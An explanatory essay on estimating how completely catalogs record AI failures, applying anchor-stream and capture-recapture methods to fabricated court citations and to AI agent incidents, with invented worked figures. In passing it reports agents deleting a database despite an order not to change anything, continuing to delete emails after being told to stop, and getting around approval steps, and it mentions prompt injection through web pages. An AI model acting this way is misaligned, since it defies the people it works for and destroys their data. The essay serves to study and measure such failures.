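Epidemiologists have a method for this situation called the "anchor stream" design. Robert Lyles and others proposed it shortly before *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extended it. The design requires a complete list of the people who could have a disease. Existing records identify some of those who have it, but the records may be incomplete and favor certain kinds of patient. The researchers then draw a random sample from the complete list and examine everyone in it carefully.

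Ge and colleagues wanted to know how many breast cancer patients in the Atlanta area had a recurrence. They already had reports of recurrences going back to 2013. In May 2022 they drew a random sample of 200 patients from the state cancer registry, and trained staff read each patient's medical records.

Because the researchers choose the sample at random, every patient has the same chance of selection, whether or not they are in the existing records. This makes the two lists independent and meets the condition of equal capture in at least one list. With ordinary catalogs, a researcher has to argue for both assumptions, and the argument is often weak.

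The share of sampled cases that also appear in the existing records therefore directly estimates how complete those records are. The method also works with several existing lists, however much they depend on one another, because the researcher merges them into one. An audit could estimate the joint coverage of Charlotin's database, the AIID and AIAAIC this way without choosing a value of θ.

Court filings suit the method because researchers can list them. *Pro Se Automation*, a study of people who sue without a lawyer, uses 46 million entries from PACER, the federal courts' online records service. A random sample of filings would include fabrications that no judge or opponent noticed. Unlike California's collision reports, it wouldn't depend on anyone's willingness to report a failure.

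### A worked audit

No audit of this kind appears to have been published as of December 2026. The following figures are invented.

Suppose people filed 200,000 briefs and motions in a group of federal courts in one year. After waiting another year for the courts to respond, a researcher draws 4,000 of the filings at random and checks whether every cited case exists. The researcher finds 40 filings with fabricated citations and looks up each one in Charlotin's database. Six are there, so the database covers an estimated 6 / 40, or 15 percent, of such filings.

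A suitable 95 percent interval for a share p out of n cases, known as the Wilson interval, is:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 0.15, n is 40 and z is 1.96, so coverage is probably between 7 and 29 percent. If the search is perfect, the likelihood ratio for novelty is 1 / (1 − c), which is 1.18 at the estimate, 1.08 at the lower end of the interval and 1.41 at the upper end.

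Suppose a law firm finds that its AI tool has invented an expert's report, and a search of the database finds no similar case. If the firm was 50 percent sure before the search that this was new, it should now be about 54 percent sure. Even at the upper end of the interval, it should be less than 60 percent sure. The audit found only six matches, but they are enough to show that the search is weak evidence of novelty.

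The researcher can narrow the interval by also counting how many of the 200,000 filings are in the database. Ge and colleagues give this formula for the total, which assumes that all the existing records are correct:

total = cases in the catalog + (sampled cases not in the catalog) / (sampling rate)

If 300 of the filings are in the database, the estimated total is 300 + 34 / 0.02, or 2,000. The standard error is √(34 × 0.98) / 0.02, or about 289, so the 95 percent interval runs from about 1,430 to 2,570. Dividing 300 by each end of the interval gives coverage of 12 to 21 percent, which puts the likelihood ratio between 1.13 and 1.26.

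The ordinary two-list formula also gives 2,000 (300 × 40 / 6), but its standard error is about 745, roughly 2.6 times as large, because it uses an estimate of the sampling rate based on the six matches instead of the known rate of exactly 2 percent.

An audit is informative even if it finds no matches. If none of the 40 filings were in the database, the Wilson interval would put coverage below about 9 percent and the likelihood ratio below 1.10.

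### Errors in the audit

The anchor stream design requires an accurate test for everyone in the sample. Software alone can't yet provide such a test for citations, partly because free court databases are incomplete. Liu and colleagues looked up 27,949 citations from real briefs in CourtListener, a free collection of court opinions, and about 10 percent were missing.

Concluding that a citation is fake because a lookup fails is another argument from silence. If CourtListener contains 90 percent of real citations and no fake ones, a lookup is about 10 times as likely to fail for a fake citation as for a real one (a likelihood ratio of 10). But if only one citation in 100 is fake, most missing citations are still real. Out of 10,000 citations, the lookup fails for all 100 fakes and about 990 real ones, so only about 9 percent of the missing citations are fake.

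Some models evidently give too much weight to a failed lookup. The test included 129 genuine citations that were missing from CourtListener. Qwen3.5 flagged 66 percent of them as errors, while GPT-5, which searched other sources more often, flagged 24 percent.

False alarms would make the database look less complete than it is, because courts are unlikely to have condemned genuine citations. If the researcher wrongly added 20 filings to the 40 real cases, estimated coverage would fall from 15 to 10 percent. A person can prevent most of this error by checking the flagged filings on Westlaw. If software flags all 40 real cases and 5 percent of the other 3,960 filings, the person would check 238 filings instead of 4,000.

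An auditor shouldn't count a human citation error as a fabrication if the intended case is obvious. Liu and colleagues' software found more than ten human errors in the original briefs, such as citing volume 216 of a series of court reports instead of volume 276. Running the same audit on filings from before ChatGPT would show how many human errors are still counted as fabrications. *The New Pro Se* (2026) takes a similar precaution with AI-like writing in complaints by measuring the increase over the level before AI tools were public.

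Missed fabrications don't bias the coverage estimate if the auditor is equally likely to miss those in the database and those outside it. But if the auditor can see the rest of the case file, a judge's order about fake citations will make the ones in the database harder to miss. Suppose the auditor finds all six filings that are in the database but only 24 of the other 34. Coverage then appears to be 6/30, or 20 percent, instead of 6/40, or 15 percent. To avoid this, the auditor should read each filing without seeing what happened later in the case.

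Training the detection software on Charlotin's database could cause the same problem. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes how Stanford researchers calibrated detectors of AI-written text using a benchmark built from the database. This is a sensible way to study how common AI drafting is, but in a coverage audit, such a detector might be best at finding filings that resemble those courts have already caught.

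An audit of citations doesn't need to establish who wrote the text, which is much harder than checking the citations. The Stanford researchers found that one detector flagged from 10 to 98 percent of the same complaints, depending on its settings. Most of the January 2026 entries in Charlotin's database list the AI tool only as "Implied".

It would be easiest to start with cases that don't exist and leave out real cases that a filing misrepresents. Demir gave ten models passages from court opinions and asked which of several rulings each passage was citing. When none of the rulings was correct, the models still chose one 30 to 86 percent of the time. Models like these could easily accept a misrepresented case as genuine support. To match, the researcher would have to exclude database entries that involve only misrepresentation.

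### Rare failures and missing lists

The sample has to be large when the failure is rare. If one filing in 1,000 contained a fabricated citation, the researcher would need to check about 40,000 filings to find 40 that did. Narrowing the first interval to about 5 percentage points either side of 15 percent would take roughly 196 such filings, which means checking about 19,600 if 1 percent contain a fabricated citation.

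A researcher can reduce the work by sampling more heavily where fabrications are common, such as in filings by people without lawyers, who account for about 60 percent of Charlotin's US cases. The researcher then has to divide each group's counts by its sampling rate. Suppose a 10 percent sample of filings by people without lawyers contains 30 fabrications, three of them in the database, and a 2 percent sample of lawyers' filings contains 10, also with three in the database. The first sample represents 300 fabrications, with 30 in the database, and the second represents 500, with 150 in the database. Estimated coverage is therefore 180 / 800, or 22.5 percent, whereas the unweighted count of 6 out of 40 would give 15 percent.

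The list also has to cover the right population. PACER charges by the page, so a researcher might prefer to sample from CourtListener, but filings in prominent cases may be more likely both to appear there and to have attracted scrutiny. The database of fabricated citations would then look more complete than it is. A federal sample also leaves out state courts. The Stanford researchers obtained complaints from four state courts, which suggests that a wider audit is possible, though complaints usually cite fewer cases than briefs do.

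Most uses of AI leave no public list to sample from. Published research papers are one exception, and an auditor could check their references in much the same way. Chatbot companies may have conversation logs and employers may have records of hiring decisions, but outsiders can't sample them unless the company agrees or the law requires access. There may be no complete list of scam calls that use cloned voices.

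## AI agent failures: from counting incidents to counting failure modes

Fabricated citations are clearly not a new kind of failure, because many courts have already dealt with them. It is harder to tell whether an AI agent's failure is new, because agents can delete files, spend money and send messages, and so can fail in many more ways. A company whose agent has just wiped a customer's files wants to know whether agents have done this before. The company is asking about a failure mode, but the catalogs list incidents, so it needs a way to estimate what share of failure modes the catalogs cover from the share of incidents they cover.

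### What the Agent Incident Registry records

According to its website, the Agent Incident Registry can help security teams answer the "has this happened before" question during an incident. Kumar and colleagues analyzed its 487 records as of September 5, 2026. Several of its fields describe how a failure happened:

- Surface: which of 12 kinds of system was involved, such as a coding agent or a browser agent.
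- Vector family: which of eight kinds of trigger started the failure, such as a malicious instruction hidden in a web page, or the agent's own action with no attacker involved.
- Autonomy: one of four levels, from an assistant to a fully autonomous system.
- Causal role: whether the agent acted, was the target, or produced output that a person acted on.

A reviewer can therefore search by mechanism as well as by wording. This is harder in the older catalogs. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither the AIID nor AIAAIC records how autonomous an agent was, whether a person had to approve its actions, or whether anyone could undo the result.

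The registry gives each event one record, however many reports describe it, and each attack campaign one record, however many victims it had. If attackers exploit a weakness that already has a record, the curators add a second only when the attack has its own source and raises a separate question of harm. If agents at two unrelated companies each deleted a database, each incident would presumably get its own record. The number of records for a failure mode is therefore a poor guide to how often it has occurred.

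Many of the records also describe possible harm rather than actual harm. Of the 487 records, 285 are security disclosures or research demonstrations, and only five of those involved real harm. The whole registry has 184 records that involved real harm. Only those 184 count as precedents for a team claiming that a failure has never hurt anyone before, but a team claiming that nobody has even shown the failure to be possible needs to search all 487.

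For 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't show whether a safeguard worked, and none of the records shows what level of access the agent had to its tools. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* explains that public databases usually lack sensitive information, such as an agent's written reasoning, that investigators may need to find the cause of an incident. A reviewer looking for agents that got around an approval step could therefore read a relevant record without recognizing it.

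### How many agent incidents the catalogs share

Nobody appears to have estimated the registry's coverage, but Wang and colleagues report two overlaps between the AIID and AIAAIC. In one comparison, they took incidents with "agent" in their titles, 20 from AIAAIC and 16 from the AIID, and found six in both. The two-list estimate of the total is 20 × 16 / 6, or about 53 incidents, with a 95 percent interval of 37 to 106. Together, the two lists contain 30 distinct incidents, about 56 percent of the estimated total.

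A wider search, using the names of 98 agent products, the catalogs' tags and words in titles, found 979 records, of which only 29 were duplicates between the catalogs. Removing the duplicates left 641 records from AIAAIC and 309 from the AIID. The estimated total is 7,100 to 7,500 incidents, depending on which catalog's copies were removed, so the two catalogs together would cover only about 13 percent.

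Either search could find an event in one catalog but miss it in the other because the editors worded or tagged it differently, which makes coverage look too low. Shared news sources make it look too high. Even for publicly reported incidents, true coverage could be well outside the range of 13 to 56 percent.

### From incidents to modes

Suppose a failure mode has occurred k times, and each incident has the same independent capture probability, p. One incident escapes the catalog with probability 1 − p, so all of them escape with probability:

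(1 − p)ᵏ

If the reviewer never misses an entry or makes a false match, the likelihood ratio for novelty is 1 / (1 − p)ᵏ. Ecologists use the same formula for repeated surveys of a site, with visits in place of past incidents.

If p is 0.1 and the mode has occurred 20 times, the chance that the catalog missed every incident is 0.9²⁰, or 12 percent. The mode's absence from the catalog therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 8, which would raise a 50 percent probability that the mode is new to 89 percent. So a catalog that contains only a tenth of all incidents can still be fairly good evidence of whether a mode is new.

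An imperfect search weakens this evidence because it lowers p to p × s, where s is the search's sensitivity. If recognizing the mode requires knowing whether a safeguard worked, only 97 of the registry's 487 records (20 percent) could reveal a match. With p at 0.1 and s at 0.2, a search would miss all 20 incidents 67 percent of the time, and the ratio would be 1.5.

Whether one incident stays secret also has to be independent of whether the others do, at least until the first is reported. Journalists can lose interest after that, because the catalog needs only one case. Suppose instead that the 20 incidents happened at four companies, each of which had a 10 percent chance of disclosing all of its incidents and otherwise disclosed none. The chance of missing all 20 would be 0.9⁴, or 66 percent, and the ratio would again be 1.5.

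### When some modes stay hidden

A more general problem is that p may differ between modes. In the registry, a single independent research site is the first source for 75 of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted. Weaknesses that such researchers look for have a good chance of getting into the registry, but a failure such as filing an invoice under the wrong customer probably has almost no chance, even if it happens every day.

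One way to model this is to give each mode its own p, drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. With parameters 0.5 and 4.5, the mean is 0.5 / (0.5 + 4.5), which is still 0.1. But about half of the modes have a p below 5 percent, and nearly a quarter have one below 1 percent. The average chance that all k incidents escape is now a product of k fractions:

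(4.5 / 5) × (5.5 / 6) × (6.5 / 7) × …

Each fraction is the chance that the catalog misses the next incident after missing all the earlier ones. The fractions rise because each further miss makes it more likely that the failure mode is hidden. For 20 incidents, the product is 42 percent and the likelihood ratio is 2.4, so an empty search raises a 50 percent probability of novelty to only 70 percent.

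| Times the mode has occurred | All missed, p = 0.1 for every mode | Likelihood ratio | All missed, p varies around 0.1 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1.11 | 90% | 1.11 |
| 2 | 81% | 1.23 | 83% | 1.21 |
| 5 | 59% | 1.7 | 68% | 1.5 |
| 20 | 12% | 8.2 | 42% | 2.4 |
| 100 | 0.003% | 38,000 | 20% | 4.9 |

When p varies in this way, a mode would need to have occurred about 280 times, rather than 20, for an empty search to give a ratio of 8. If some modes can't enter the catalog at all, the ratio has a ceiling, however often a mode occurs. The ceiling is 4 if a quarter of modes can't enter.

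The beta distribution is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how p varies between modes of agent failure. However, any variation in p lowers the ratio for a mode that has occurred more than once, so the simple formula gives an upper limit on that ratio for a given average p.

### Modes that have occurred once or twice

A mode with one previous incident has only one chance to get into the catalog. With p at 0.1, an empty search gives a ratio of 1.11, which raises a 50 percent probability of novelty to 53 percent. With two previous incidents, the probability rises from 50 to 55 percent. An empty search is good evidence that a failure isn't common but very weak evidence of whether it has happened once before.

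The team doesn't know k, so it has to average the chance of an empty search over the plausible values. Suppose half of the old modes have occurred once and half have occurred 20 times. The catalog misses 90 percent of the first group and 12 percent of the second, an average of 51 percent, so the ratio is about 2. 88 percent of the old modes it misses have occurred only once.

Rare modes may account for a large share of agent failures. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, studied public records of people working with coding agents. A language model described the main failure in each of 738 failed sessions, and software sorted the descriptions into 538 modes. At least 338 of these modes must have occurred only once, because the other 200 would account for the remaining 400 sessions even if each had occurred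 just twice.

Counts like these can help a team choose its prior. I. J. Good published the Good-Turing estimate in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. It estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind as the share of past observations that are the only one of their kind. Here that share is at least 338 / 738, or 46 percent, so if another session like these failed, there would be nearly an even chance of a failure mode that wasn't on the list.

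*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) shows that this estimate is too high on average. It also stresses that the estimate needs a report of every encounter with a defect, not a curated list with one entry per bug. The Agent Incident Registry merges campaigns into single records, which removes some of the repeats that the estimate relies on. A company with full logs of its own agent could use the method, but it would learn only how often to expect a failure missing from its own records, even though that failure might be routine at another company.

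### How finely to divide failure modes

All of these calculations depend on what counts as the same mode. Li and colleagues treated failures as the same if one concrete safeguard could detect or prevent them both. This rule is practical because a developer who has installed that safeguard doesn't need to treat the second failure as new. But when they had a language model apply the rule to groups of similar descriptions, it sorted the failures into 451 modes instead of 538. This lowers the minimum number of modes that occurred only once from 338 to 164, and the minimum Good-Turing estimate from 46 to 22 percent.

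Wang and colleagues used much broader categories, sorting 695 incidents into 12 modes, the rarest of which had 38 incidents. They then checked 280 other records for incidents their search had missed. They found 23 more relevant incidents, all of which fit the same 12 modes, so few agent failures seem new when the categories are this broad.

Their categories also divide failures along different lines than a developer might. Five of their examples involve an agent deleting someone's data, and each illustrates a different mode:

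- Insufficient control: Replit's agent deleted a database despite an order not to change anything.
- No timely intervention: a Cursor agent deleted a company's database and backups in about nine seconds.
- No effective repair: Google's Antigravity erased a drive with a command that bypassed the recycle bin.
- Limited visibility: the user of Claude Cowork couldn't see that it was removing a folder of family photos.
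- Intervention failure: an OpenClaw agent went on deleting emails after its user told it to stop.

Someone who defines the mode as "agent deletes data" would see five incidents of one mode. The registry's own fields allow anything from eight modes, using the vector families alone, to 384, using every combination of surface, vector family and autonomy. (One of the eight families is "other". It contains 113 records, which may have nothing in common.)

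The choice changes a two-list estimate even when the catalogs stay exactly the same. In this invented example, a researcher groups the same entries from two catalogs in three ways:

| Modes defined by | In first catalog | In second catalog | In both | Estimated total | Joint coverage | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action, cause and missing safeguard | 50 | 35 | 7 | 250 | 31% | 1.5 |
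| Action and cause | 24 | 20 | 12 | 40 | 80% | 5 |
| Action only | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 100% | No limit |

Each row estimates a different population, so the totals don't contradict one another. A team should use the same definition to search for failures and to report coverage. Otherwise it could search with the narrow definition, which makes almost any failure look new, and then quote the coverage for a broader one. Very narrow definitions make estimating coverage pointless. In one analysis, *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) grouped short texts by the words they shared. At the finer setting, nearly every text became its own kind, and the estimated chance that the next text would be a new kind stayed close to 100 percent.

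Unequal capture also biases estimates of the number of failure modes, even when it doesn't bias estimates of the number of incidents. Suppose 100 modes have each occurred 20 times and 900 have each occurred once. Two independent catalogs each include 10 percent of the 2,900 incidents, so each has 290 and they share 29. The two-list estimate of the number of incidents is 290 × 290 / 29 = 2,900, which is correct.

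But each catalog contains about 88 of the 100 frequent modes and only 90 of the 900 rare ones. On average, each catalog has 178 modes and the two share 86, which gives an estimate of about 370 modes when there are 1,000. Together the catalogs appear to cover 73 percent of the modes but actually cover 27 percent, and the likelihood ratio is 1.4 instead of 3.8. A researcher would do better to estimate p from incidents and then consider several values of k.

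### Estimating the number of causes and effects

At least one earlier study used overlap to count described kinds of things. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (Berenberg and Bagrow, 2018) estimates how many causes and effects people recognize, using statements such as "virus causes sickness" from two public databases, Wikidata and ConceptNet. Wikidata had 5,316 different causes and effects and ConceptNet had 12,741, but only 208 appeared in both with exactly the same wording. This overlap gave an estimate of about 326,000 causes and effects, plus or minus 43,000.

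Different words can describe the same cause, so they also used software to merge descriptions with very similar meanings. They relaxed the similarity threshold only until the software began to merge causes with their own effects.

Merging reduced the number of distinct descriptions by about 5 percent and the estimated total by about 10 percent, to 294,000. The databases together contained just under 6 percent of that total. The change in the estimate was within the margin of error, but the threshold for merging was strict, so the software probably left many differently worded descriptions of the same thing unmerged.

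They also estimated the number of links between causes and effects. A link counted as shared only if both its cause and its effect matched, which was so rare that the estimate was 10.2 million, plus or minus 9.0 million. Defining a failure mode by both a cause and a consequence would create the same problem, because two catalogs might share hardly any failure modes.

Berenberg and Bagrow acknowledge that their figures depend on the databases being independent samples, and they recommend repeating a survey designed for the purpose. Unequal capture is another concern, since both databases are more likely to include a familiar idea such as anxiety than an obscure one. The effect on an estimate can be large. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) describes a 1998 estimate of the size of the web from the overlap between search engines. A later analysis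 that allowed for unequal capture produced a total about 2.5 times as high.

### The objection from software security

Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, argues that capture-recapture doesn't work for vulnerabilities found by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see which ones crash it. According to Spring, it often isn't clear whether two crashes come from the same vulnerability, and the discoveries aren't statistically independent.

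Spring considers counting two crashes as the same if one fix would eliminate both, a rule much like the one Li and colleagues later used. But the same problem then arises with fixes, because someone has to decide whether changes to several lines of code are one fix or two.

Later work on fuzzing supports the first reason. Researchers often compare crashes by the functions that were running at the time. *FirmReBugger* (2026) shows that this can lead them to count one bug twice or merge two different bugs. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026), a test of how well language models find bugs, still identifies crashes by the type of fault and up to three function names, because checking the cause of every crash by hand would be impractical.

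This is a serious problem for estimating the total number of modes, but less so for a single search. A team can define its own mode, such as "agent deletes files outside the folder it was given", and have two people check whether they agree on which entries match, without dividing every other failure into modes. The coverage estimate does require dividing all the failures, but a researcher can at least repeat the calculation with several groupings and report how much the result changes.

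The second reason is harder to answer. Two similar fuzzing tools tend to find the same easy bugs, just as two catalogs tend to pick up the same news stories, so the estimate again needs a range for θ. *PROBE* (2026) estimates the number of bugs from the order in which a project's maintainers fixed them, so it doesn't need a second list. However, its model assumes that the chance of fixing each remaining bug stays constant from one fix to the next.

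Spring argues more broadly that the supply of undiscovered vulnerabilities is practically unlimited, which would leave no fixed total to estimate. The number of possible agent failures may also be unlimited. But a claim that a failure is new concerns only the failures that have already occurred, and their number is finite on any given date.

A random sample of agent sessions would avoid the need for independent catalogs, as it does for court filings. The sessions that Li and colleagues used are public, so a researcher could check the Agent Incident Registry for an earlier record of the mode of each of the 738 failures. If 74 of the failures had such a record, the registry would cover about 10 percent of such failures, with common modes counting more than rare ones. Many of the failures might be too minor for the registry to include, and the researcher would have to exclude those before calculating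 coverage. The result would apply only to coding agents in public software projects.
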